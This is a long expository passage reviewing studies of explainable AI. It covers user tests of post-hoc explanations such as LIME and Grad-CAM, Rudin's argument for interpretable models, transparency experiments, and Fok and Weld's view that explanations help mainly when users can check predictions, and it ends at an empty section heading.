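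Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were not experts in machine learning looked at six posts with short explanations of two classifiers' predictions, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions of the experiment, each of which had 100 workers. They did best with LIME explanations of posts that covered many different features. In a second experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about four minutes each, it was much more accurate on web pages the workers had never seen.

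In their best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

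The explanations succeeded by making people trust the model less, which a satisfaction rating could not have measured. However, no group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may come from repetition. A rise from 12 to 25 of the 27 students seems too large for repetition alone to explain. A bigger limitation is that the students were more like developers than end users.

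The tests of Grad-CAM compared one kind of heatmap with another. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained two kinds of object, showed 43 workers a map computed for one of the two kinds, and asked which kind it was. Workers were right 44% of the time with an older kind of map called Guided Backpropagation, slightly worse than guessing, and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the older map with a Grad-CAM heatmap.

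Another 54 workers compared maps from two networks, one of which was clearly more accurate overall. They saw only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2. The better network averaged 1.00 with the older maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Workers could therefore tell which network was better without seeing either make a mistake.

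*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which refined Grad-CAM, used a weaker test. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning saw two heatmaps for each of 250 images and picked the one that best described the object. The new method scored about 110 and Grad-CAM 56, and the two did about equally well on the rest. The paper treats this preference as evidence of greater trust in the network. But a map that covers the wolf would win such a test even if the network had relied only on the snow. None of these heatmap tests included people who saw no explanation, so they can rank methods but not show how much an explanation adds.

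### Accuracy and explainability as users see them

Researchers often draw accuracy and explainability as a curve, with deep networks at the accurate but opaque end and linear regression at the other. Herm and colleagues noted that these drawings came from theory and that nobody had checked them with end users. Their first experiment compared five classes of model:

- linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features
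- a decision tree
- a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them
- a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees (here 100)
- a deep neural network

They trained all five on two datasets: a table of 303 patients, with 13 possible indicators of heart disease for each, and a set of 3,762 brain scans. The raters were medical students recruited through Prolific, 100 for the heart data and 101 for the scans, and about four in ten had no experience with AI. Each student saw how all five models presented their predictions, in random order and without any information about accuracy. The network's predictions came without an explanation. The students rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

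| Model | Accuracy, heart data | Median rating, heart data | Accuracy, brain scans | Median rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The network was the most accurate model and had the lowest rating on both datasets, as the curve predicts. The other models do not fit the curve. Linear regression should have had the highest rating, but students preferred the two tree-based models. Herm and colleagues therefore describe three groups instead of a gradual slope: no explainability for the network, a middling level for the regression and the support vector machine, and a high level for the trees. In a 2021 precursor to the study, they had already found, using four datasets, that the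 trade-off was less gradual than assumed in theory and varied between applications.

On the heart data, the case for keeping the network is weak. It was only two percentage points more accurate than the support vector machine, and only linear regression differed significantly from the rest. Herm and colleagues advise readers to consider Rudin's call for interpretable models in such cases. On the brain scans, however, the network was 23 points more accurate than its nearest competitor, and the decision tree's rating had dropped from 6 to 4, so giving up the network would have sacrificed much accuracy for a modest gain in explainability.

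But the competing models were weak on the scans. A program that always answered "no tumour" would have been right about 55% of the time. The decision tree did less than three points better than that, and linear regression did 11 points worse. Linear regression is also an odd choice for yes-or-no questions, where logistic regression is the usual linear method. The experiment shows that a deep network beats these quick alternatives on images, but not that it beats the best interpretable model someone could build.

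A person can follow one small tree but not a hundred, so by Lipton's test of simulatability the random forest should have done much worse than the single tree. Yet its median rating was the same on the scans and only one point lower on the heart data. Herm and colleagues suspect that this is because students did not see all the trees. If so, the students were rating the display, and a simple display can earn a complex model a good rating. That may be a flaw in the measure, but post-hoc explanations are based on the same idea of showing people something simpler than the model.

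### What an added explanation changes

In the second experiment, another 98 medical students rated the same brain-scan network, with its accuracy of 89.45%, under six conditions. One had no explanation, and the others each had one of five explanation types. The medians were:

- no explanation: 2
- "how" (areas that matter to the network overall): 3
- "how to" (an altered scan that gets a different prediction): 4
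- "why not" (areas of this scan that did not matter): 5
- "why" (areas of this scan that mattered): 6
- "what else" (similar scans with their predictions): 6

Each type of explanation was rated significantly higher than no explanation. With medians used in place of means, the gap between no explanation and "why" is about three standard deviations, a very large effect. Differences between the six conditions account for about 42% of the variation in the ratings.

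Together, the two experiments are the best evidence for this view. On brain scans, the network with a "why" explanation was more accurate than the decision tree (89% versus 58%), and students rated it higher (6 versus 4). The ratings come from different groups of students, but both groups gave the network without an explanation a 2, which suggests that they used the scale in a similar way.

But the choice of explanation matters a lot. With a "how" explanation, the network's median was 3, the same as for linear regression and lower than the decision tree's. A hospital that added this explanation would have kept its accurate network, but its doctors would have seen little benefit.

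### Why some types get higher ratings

Herm and colleagues give two reasons for the ranking. Users prefer explanations that take little mental effort, and they prefer local explanations to global ones. End users want to complete a task, whereas developers need to know how the network behaves across many cases.

The gap between the ratings for "why" and "why not" supports the first reason. If every area of a scan either mattered or didn't, the two pictures contain the same information, and swapping the colours turns one into the other. Students still rated "why" higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Having to read a negative seems to have lowered the "why not" rating by a point.

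The second reason depends on the disputed classification of "how to" and "what else". In Herm and colleagues' classification, the local types have medians of 6, 5 and 6, and the global types have medians of 3 and 4. Herm swapped the two disputed types in a follow-up study a year later. That changes the local medians to 6, 5 and 4 and the global medians to 3 and 6, so the gap between local and global types largely disappears. Still, "how", the one type that everybody calls global, had the lowest rating of the five.

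Herm and colleagues also suggest that "why" did well because it pointed directly at the tumour and so supported the user's own view of its size and location. This seems plausible, but help with reading the scan is different from information about the network. In the invented hospital, where the network relied on a printed label, users would have given the same praise to a heatmap that covered something tumour-like. The experiment was not designed to detect this problem, since Herm and colleagues say that they compared users' preferences independently of how well each type can explain the model correctly.

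### Limits of the rating experiments

The comparison with no explanation is less informative than the large gap suggests. Students rated how good an explanation was, so the condition without one was almost guaranteed a low score. A placebic explanation, such as a white patch in a random place, would have been a much stronger control. If students had given the random patch a 5, most of the effect would have come from the presence of a picture. The comparisons between the five types of explanation do not have this problem because they all include a picture and text.

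The study also measured only first impressions. Many students were probably seeing such displays for the first time, with no time pressure and no chance to learn from mistakes. Herm and colleagues expect that practice could make the more demanding types easier to read, which might change the ranking. They chose students because experienced clinicians can have strong opinions about medical AI, but the ratings may therefore not carry over to the doctors who would use such a system now. Each type was also shown in only one visual design, so a low score for "how" may reflect a poor picture as much as a poor kind of explanation. They leave the question of whether explanations would work better in pairs or triplets to later research.

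Participants in these experiments only had to rate the explanations. Herm and colleagues assume that perception, understanding and performance go together, based on their own earlier study, *I Don't Get It, but It Seems Valid!* (Herm, Wanner and colleagues, 2021). In that study, they asked 165 participants to rate several models and one post-hoc explanation, then tested them with questions on retention, transfer and recall. The post-hoc explanation did well on both the ratings and the questions. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one kind of post-hoc explanation, and in other experiments ratings have not matched understanding.

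The statistics also have a flaw, though it is probably harmless. Each of the 98 students rated six conditions, giving 588 ratings. Herm and colleagues compared the conditions with an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce. They report 582 residual degrees of freedom (588 minus the six conditions), which would be correct if 588 people had each given one rating. A standard analysis of repeated ratings would have 485 (97 × 5). The first experiment has the same problem, with 495 and 500 residual degrees of freedom where such an analysis would have 396 and 400.

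Suppose one student rates two displays 2 and 4, and another rates them 4 and 6. Both rate the second display two points higher, so they agree on the difference. If the four ratings came from four different people, the scores for the two displays would overlap and the difference would look uncertain. Ignoring who gave which rating therefore makes the test too likely to miss a real difference, as long as students who rate one display generously also rate the other generously.

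The medians are the same either way. The overall difference between conditions is so large (the test statistic F is about 83, where a value near 1 would suggest no difference) that a correct analysis would almost certainly confirm it. Close comparisons are less certain. A correct analysis might find a difference between "why not" and "how to", the only pair that the test could not separate. It could also weaken the result of any comparison on which students disagreed strongly with one another.

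### Mental effort and correct answers

In the follow-up study, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Their task was to decide from chest X-rays whether each patient had COVID-19. Every student did this once without an explanation and once with each of the five types, then rated the mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The table shows the results alongside the ratings from the brain-scan experiment.

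| Explanation | Median rating, brain scans | Median effort, X-rays | Correct answers, X-rays | Average time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 49% | 73 s |
| How | 3 | 5 | 55% | 52 s |
| How to | 4 | 5 | 65% | 50 s |
| What else | 6 | 4 | 68% | 60 s |
| Why not | 5 | 3 | 81% | 39 s |
| Why | 6 | 2 | 87% | 35 s |

With a "why" explanation, students' accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 87%, and they needed less than half the time. But Herm describes participants as seeing an X-ray, an explanation and a text on how to read it, and describes no condition with AI but no explanation. The 49% therefore seems to be the score of students without any AI support, so the comparison may not show how much the explanation itself helped.

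The prediction alone might have helped at least as much. The network was right on 96% of its validation images. If the X-rays in the study were typical of those images, students who saw only the network's answers and copied them all would have done better than the students with "why" explanations. An explanation can also reveal the prediction, as when a highlighted patch on a lung makes students suspect disease. The students may therefore have been following the network's answer without learning anything about its reasons. Herm saw signs of possible overreliance on the simpler types of explanation, particularly "why", and called for research on whether users can detect wrong recommendations.

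The study also found that students performed better when they reported less effort, with a correlation of −0.86. This figure appears to rest on seven data points, the share of correct answers at each level of effort, rather than on the 1,476 individual answers. A rank correlation of this size with seven points gives the reported p-value of 0.024. The correlation also does not show that low effort causes correct answers, because a student who recognises the disease at once will find the task easy and get it right whatever the display.

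Similar cases ("what else") are the main exception to the idea that users like easy explanations. In the brain-scan experiment, they shared the top rating with "why". On the X-rays, they took moderate effort and more time than any other explanation, and students using them got 68% right, compared with 87% for "why". Herm guesses that users value the amount of information they provide. The two studies used different images and different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a high rating can reflect something other than ease of use.

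### From ratings to trust

Many supporters of post-hoc explanations hope that people who think better of an explanation will also trust the system more. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If that correlation came from comparing two equal groups, it would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, far below the three standard deviations for ratings of the explanation itself. Atf and Lewis call the link "moderate" in their summary but "weak" in their analysis, and the second label fits their own scale.

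The results behind that average also vary widely, and about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The variance that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation would lie between roughly zero and 0.4 in most settings. Twenty-five of the studies used interpretable models, so the evidence is not only about post-hoc explanations. And when one questionnaire measures both explainability and trust, people may rate a system highly on both simply because they like it.

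Explanations can work even if their average link to trust is weak. A good explanation should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones, so the average effect across both could be near zero even if every explanation worked perfectly. In the husky test, for example, the explanations worked by reducing trust in a bad classifier.

In a recent rating study, it moved in the wrong direction. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from three versions of an image classifier. The first was trained normally. The second had adversarial training, which uses slightly altered images designed to fool the network. The third added a step to the adversarial training that smoothed the network's internal feature maps. Each student rated 60 maps of small photographs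 and pictures of clothing on a scale from 1 to 5.

Students rated maps from the normal network 2.08 on average for giving enough information and 2.02 for trust in the classification, compared with 3.33 and 3.14 for maps from the smoothed network. When they saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand and 15% chose the normal network's. But the smoothed network, in which students reported more trust, made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary photographs. It was right on 80.8% of the test set, compared with 90.9% for the normal network, and the gap was similar for clothing. The smoothed network did better under deliberate attack, where it was right on 54% of photographs and the normal network on 5%.

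This is awkward for the view that post-hoc explanations avoid a trade-off between accuracy and good explanations. Experienced viewers thought little of the post-hoc explanations for the most accurate network. To get better ratings, Bhusal and colleagues had to change the network and give up ten points of accuracy. A different method might have done better on the normal network, since plain gradient maps are notoriously noisy. The students' comments support this, as they complained of noise in the normal network's maps and praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object. In Selvaraju and colleagues' test, workers had trusted the more accurate of two networks on the basis of its maps. Here the students put more trust in the less accurate network, which had the cleaner maps.

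## The case for using interpretable models instead

Users can rate a heatmap highly even if it misrepresents the network. Rudin sees this danger as a reason to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. The argument has three premises: a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, such errors are unacceptable when someone's freedom or health is at stake, and people who switch to an interpretable model usually lose little or no accuracy.

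### Whether a simpler explanation must mislead

Rudin's point that a perfect explanation could replace the black box applies to explanations that are simpler models imitating it. Rudin argues that if such a model agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and that a user who cannot tell which ones are wrong cannot trust any of them, or the black box.

But software can compare the two models' predictions and withhold the explanation when they disagree. The more worrying errors are in the 90% of cases where the models agree, because the simple model may reach the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.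 Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A simple model could therefore predict COMPAS's output well and still give a defendant a false reason for it.

The first premise is weaker for local explanations. In the earlier two-region example, darkening region 1 to just under 0.5 changes "tumour" to "no tumour". This statement is exactly true of the network, but too incomplete to replace it. Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations, and shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so a user who sees only the husky map could easily mistake it for good evidence of a husky.

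Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that a false explanation need not be misleading. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which treats particles as if they never interacted, and the London Underground map shows curved tunnels as straight. Such distortions are harmless when they affect only things that make no difference to the question. At low pressure and high temperature, for instance, interactions between particles hardly change the relation between pressure and volume. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption had to be dropped.

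By this standard, a local explanation may ignore how the network treats very different scans, but it must not misstate what determined the result for the scan it explains. This answers Rudin's claim in principle, but Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail to meet the standard. Whether a distortion is harmless also depends on what the explanation is for, and *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of explanations without a purpose the field's most important misconception. "Approved, if your income were 3,000 higher" may be all that a loan applicant needs, but an auditor looking for discrimination would learn almost nothing from it.

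### What high stakes change

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) add a legal reason to want interpretable models in medicine. They argue in *Machine learning in medicine* that treating a model's recommendation like a human instruction undermines precedents on liability and negligence.

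Some of Rudin's practical examples concern long or secret models more than deep networks. COMPAS needs over 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must account for it themselves, and they may not know it is missing. These are good reasons to prefer a short, public model, but Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it.

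Another example partly supports the use of post-hoc explanations. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Rudin says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. If so, a post-hoc explanation can be good enough to catch a dangerous error, as it was with the huskies and the snow.

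The second premise can also favour a black box. If one missed tumour is too many, the additional tumours that a less accurate interpretable model would miss matter as well. Rudin's proposed rule accounts for this, since for certain high-stakes decisions it would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The case for interpretable models therefore depends largely on how often an equally accurate one exists.

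### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for tables whose columns mean something, such as age or debt. An algorithm called CORELS produced the best-known example. It searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the training cases. CORELS produced a complete model with three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

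A second case comes from credit scoring, where the company FICO held a 2018 competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on FICO's data. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* similarly describes accurate interpretable models for lending, including explainable boosting machines, which make a prediction by adding up a separate effect for each feature. Interpretability can also raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting those faults.

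Rudin argues that such results occur because a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many models perform nearly as well as the best, and if this "Rashomon set" is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Having many near-best models also limits what one model's reasons can tell a user, because two equally accurate rule lists might cite different features, and each would faithfully explain only its own predictions.

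Herm and colleagues' accuracy figures are a limited test of Rudin's view because their best shallow models are not easy to read, though the figures seem to confirm it for tables and refute it for images. The network led a support vector machine with a curved boundary by only two percentage points on the heart data, and a random forest by 23 on the brain scans. The single decision tree, which a person could follow, was over ten points behind the network even on the heart data, although that gap was not statistically significant. Rudin would probably object to the tree as well, having asked whether it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a 2018 network. Herm and colleagues did not test an optimised rule list or scoring system.

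Shallow models have a more basic handicap on images. A decision tree that works on raw pixels might test whether the pixel in row 112, column 80 is brighter than 0.6. If the patient's head lies slightly further to the left, that pixel shows different tissue. A linear model has the same problem, since it gives each position a fixed weight wherever the tumour is. With about 13 times as many weights as scans, it can also fit chance patterns in the training data. Such a model is inaccurate, and its reasons would mean nothing to a doctor anyway. Rudin accepts that limiting the number of pixels makes no sense as a definition of interpretability. A fairer comparison for the black box is a deep network that learns its own visual features but has a readable final step.

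### Deep networks built to be interpretable

A *prototype network* compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. During training, it selects typical parts, called prototypes, for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how closely each region resembles each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. The user sees the matching pairs whose similarities produce the score. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. *SIDE* (2025) shortens the explanations and extends the approach to ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, but warns that the explanations can still mislead.

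In a *concept bottleneck*, the network first scores named concepts, such as "swelling" or "irregular border" for a brain scan, and then predicts the class from those scores.

In both designs, an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities or concept scores, and people can't interpret that part. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, cite several studies suggesting that the resulting explanations may be unfaithful. In the invented hospital, a bottleneck model could report an "irregular border" because it had detected the printed label. People could follow the model's last step, but the explanation would be false.

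*B-cos networks* change every layer instead. Unlike an ordinary neuron, a B-cos neuron adds no constant to its weighted sum, and its output is

(ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how well the input's pattern matches the weights. B is a setting that controls how strongly a poor match reduces the output. For any given image, every layer amounts to multiplication by a fixed table of numbers, so software can combine the layers into one table and read off each pixel's contribution. Take the weights (2, 1) from the earlier example, the scan with two white regions, and B = 2. The output is about 1.34 × 0.95 = 1.27, of which region 1 contributes 0.85 and region 2 contributes 0.42.

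There is no constant left to divide between the regions, but the cosine depends on both regions, so other divisions also add up. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, for example, would give 1.06 and 0.21. The B-cos division has the advantage of using the numbers by which the network multiplied the input.

B-cos maps show which pixels matter but not which concepts the network detects in them. FaCT, a model built by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, adds a sparse autoencoder to a B-cos network. The autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this representation, so the final score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and software can trace each concept back to pixels. When FaCT misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, its explanation showed that concepts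 for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both scores. Adding the dictionary lowered the B-cos network's ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points.

FaCT's concepts come without names, so a person has to work out what each one means from the images that activate it most. In a user study, 38 volunteers saw ten such images per concept and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the individual channels of a plain B-cos network. Highlighting the relevant pixels also helped, especially for concepts from early layers, where it added about half a point. But the published comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and concepts chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when rated again, even without highlighting.

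Some concepts still got low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation is not necessarily interpretable, and that nobody knows whether a network without the obscure concepts could be as accurate. The volunteers also judged concepts one at a time and did not predict FaCT's output or use it to make a decision, so their ratings have the same limitation as the medical students' ratings of heatmaps.

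### What people do with a transparent model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how people use a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some used a model with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others used one with eight. Half saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw a black box. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the apartments, and the models made the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

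In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those with the transparent two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who were shown the numbers in an eight-feature model were the worst, behind even the participants with black-box models.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, people with the transparent two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model. People with the transparent model reported slightly more confidence in it, but a second experiment with lower apartment prices did not reproduce that difference.

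The most surprising result was that people who could see inside the model corrected one of its mistakes less than people with a black box did. The model had greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The difference appeared in the first two experiments but disappeared in the third, in which participants estimated every price before they learned about the model.

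Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model if they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference between the transparent model and the black box if they were.

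These experiments do not show whether Rudin's alternative is better than post-hoc explanation, because the black-box groups saw predictions with no explanation. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the experiments covered a single task. But a two-feature formula is about as faithful and simple as an explanation can be, and it still did not improve decisions. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for designers, who can produce explanations that match the model closely but are useless to people, or that are easy to use but only loosely connected to the model.

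Transparency did help the researchers, who could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the coefficients and seen how much the model added to its price estimate for an extra bathroom. They had time to study the model and were looking for its weaknesses. The participants were trying to price an apartment, and a sentence directing their attention to the right place, rather than the model's transparency, helped them notice the mistake.

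## The case that explanations help only when users can check the prediction

People who could read every number in an apartment-pricing model didn't use it any better than people who couldn't. Fok and Weld explain such results by arguing that users can rarely tell whether an answer is right from knowing how the model reached it, and that an explanation won't improve a decision unless it helps the user verify the answer. Their claim covers single decisions made with AI advice. They accept that explanations may be more useful for other purposes, such as debugging or auditing a model.

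### Cheap and costly checks

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A program reports that there is a way out, and a user who sees only this answer must trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take very long to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match may require trying an enormous number of combinations, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each link.

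Two explanations can look alike even though only one lets the user check the prediction. Suppose a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the city, so the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. Another system is asked whether a film review is positive. It wrongly answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is a plausible reason, but the review ends by condemning the film. To discover this, the user has to read the whole review, which means doing the task without the system's help.

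Some answers can be checked in only one direction. A valid path through a maze shows that the maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that there is none. The same is probably true of brain scans. Radiologists know what tumours look like, so a highlighted spot could help one confirm a small tumour they had overlooked. No highlighted area can confirm "no tumour", because the radiologist would still have to examine the rest of the scan. Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where explanations do not allow checking. That seems too sweeping, given cases like the overlooked tumour. Explanations clearly do not allow users to check predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, which depend partly on events that haven't happened yet.

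An explanation can also expose a mistake in the model's reasoning, for example by highlighting something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. But the prediction may still be correct, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch and has saved no time.

Fok and Weld give faithfulness little weight because an argument can prove that an answer is right without describing how it was found. For example, people often solve a problem by intuition and construct the argument for their answer afterwards.

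To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform the better of the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only predictions and confidence scores. The remaining five show a clear benefit from explanations, and they are the only five in which Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people check the prediction. The match is striking, but they made these judgements themselves, about experiments whose results were already known. Experiments that vary only how hard the prediction is to check would provide better evidence.

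### Persuasion and checking in numbers

An invented example shows how a persuasive explanation differs from a checkable one. Suppose a model sorts cases into two classes and is right 80% of the time. With only two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction ends up with the right answer, so

accuracy = 0.8 × (share of correct predictions accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

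All the figures in the table are illustrative.

| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | User's accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| With a persuasive explanation | 95% | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| With a checkable explanation | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82% |

The persuasive explanation makes users accept more of the model's predictions, both correct and wrong. Per hundred cases, they gain four right answers on the 80 correct predictions and lose four on the 20 wrong ones, so their accuracy stays at 82% while their agreement with the model rises to 90%. With the checkable explanation, they gain four right answers on the correct predictions and another four on the wrong ones, which raises their accuracy to 90%. Their agreement stays at 82%, the same as without any explanation, so a researcher who measured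 only agreement would conclude that the persuasive explanation helped and the checkable one had no effect.

The result depends on how good the model is. If it were right 95% of the time and users behaved as in the table, their accuracy would be 88% with the prediction only, about 92% with the persuasive explanation and about 94% with the checkable one, still slightly below the model's own 95%. The persuasive explanation now helps because there are few wrong predictions for users to accept. Fok and Weld suspect that many reported benefits of explanations arose this way, in studies where the AI was much better than the participants.

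A checkable explanation can also make a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image-identification task with 1,000 possible answers, on which a person is right 80% of the time and the AI advising them is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right and otherwise works alone, their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%.

### Matching the form to the task

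The effort needed to check a prediction depends partly on how the explanation looks. In 1991, Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory, the idea that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits their task. According to *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022), the theory deals with spatial and symbolic tasks. For example, a graph suits someone looking for a trend, while a table suits someone who needs an exact figure.

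Haag applies the theory to AI explanations. Users build a mental picture of the problem from both the task and the display. If the two do not match, users have to translate one into the other, which takes effort and can lead to worse decisions. A surgeon deciding where to take a tissue sample can use a highlighted area directly, but would have to convert a list of pixel coordinates into a place on the scan.

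If the theory is right, no type of explanation should be best for every task. Haag found that explanation type alone had no significant effect on performance, which is consistent with the theory but also with explanation type not mattering at all. Even an explanation that suits the task may not let users check the prediction. In the film review, the highlights are on the words the user is reading, but they still support the wrong answer.

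### Experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how hard it was to check a prediction. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the ease of accepting it. In five experiments, 731 online participants tried to find the one real exit among four in a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw a highlighted path to the exit it named. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

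The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected this, since people can solve such mazes at a glance. They had also expected a benefit in 25 by 25 mazes but did not find one. In 50 by 50 mazes, the path reduced overreliance, and it also raised accuracy in an analysis they had not planned.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same steps, but participants had to trace them through the maze themselves. People given written directions accepted more wrong answers than people shown the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes, and did no better than people given no explanation. Cognitive fit theory would predict this result for a spatial task.

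Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more of a possible 100 credits for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

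In one version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This is the most dramatic result but the least useful in practice, because software that can detect the crossing could reject the path without a person looking at it.

These experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and worthwhile, but weaker evidence about post-hoc explanations of deep networks. A path through a maze is a proposed solution, whereas a heatmap over a scan shows only which areas influenced the prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this difference and also note that their paths were always accurate when the AI was right.

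They had first tried another task in two studies, where participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted, much like Fok and Weld's Einstein example. The effects looked small, so they stopped early and did not publish the figures. They suspect the task was too easy, because many participants reported skimming the text for key words. That fits their theory, but the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers decide whether a task was difficult enough only after seeing the results.

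### Making users think first

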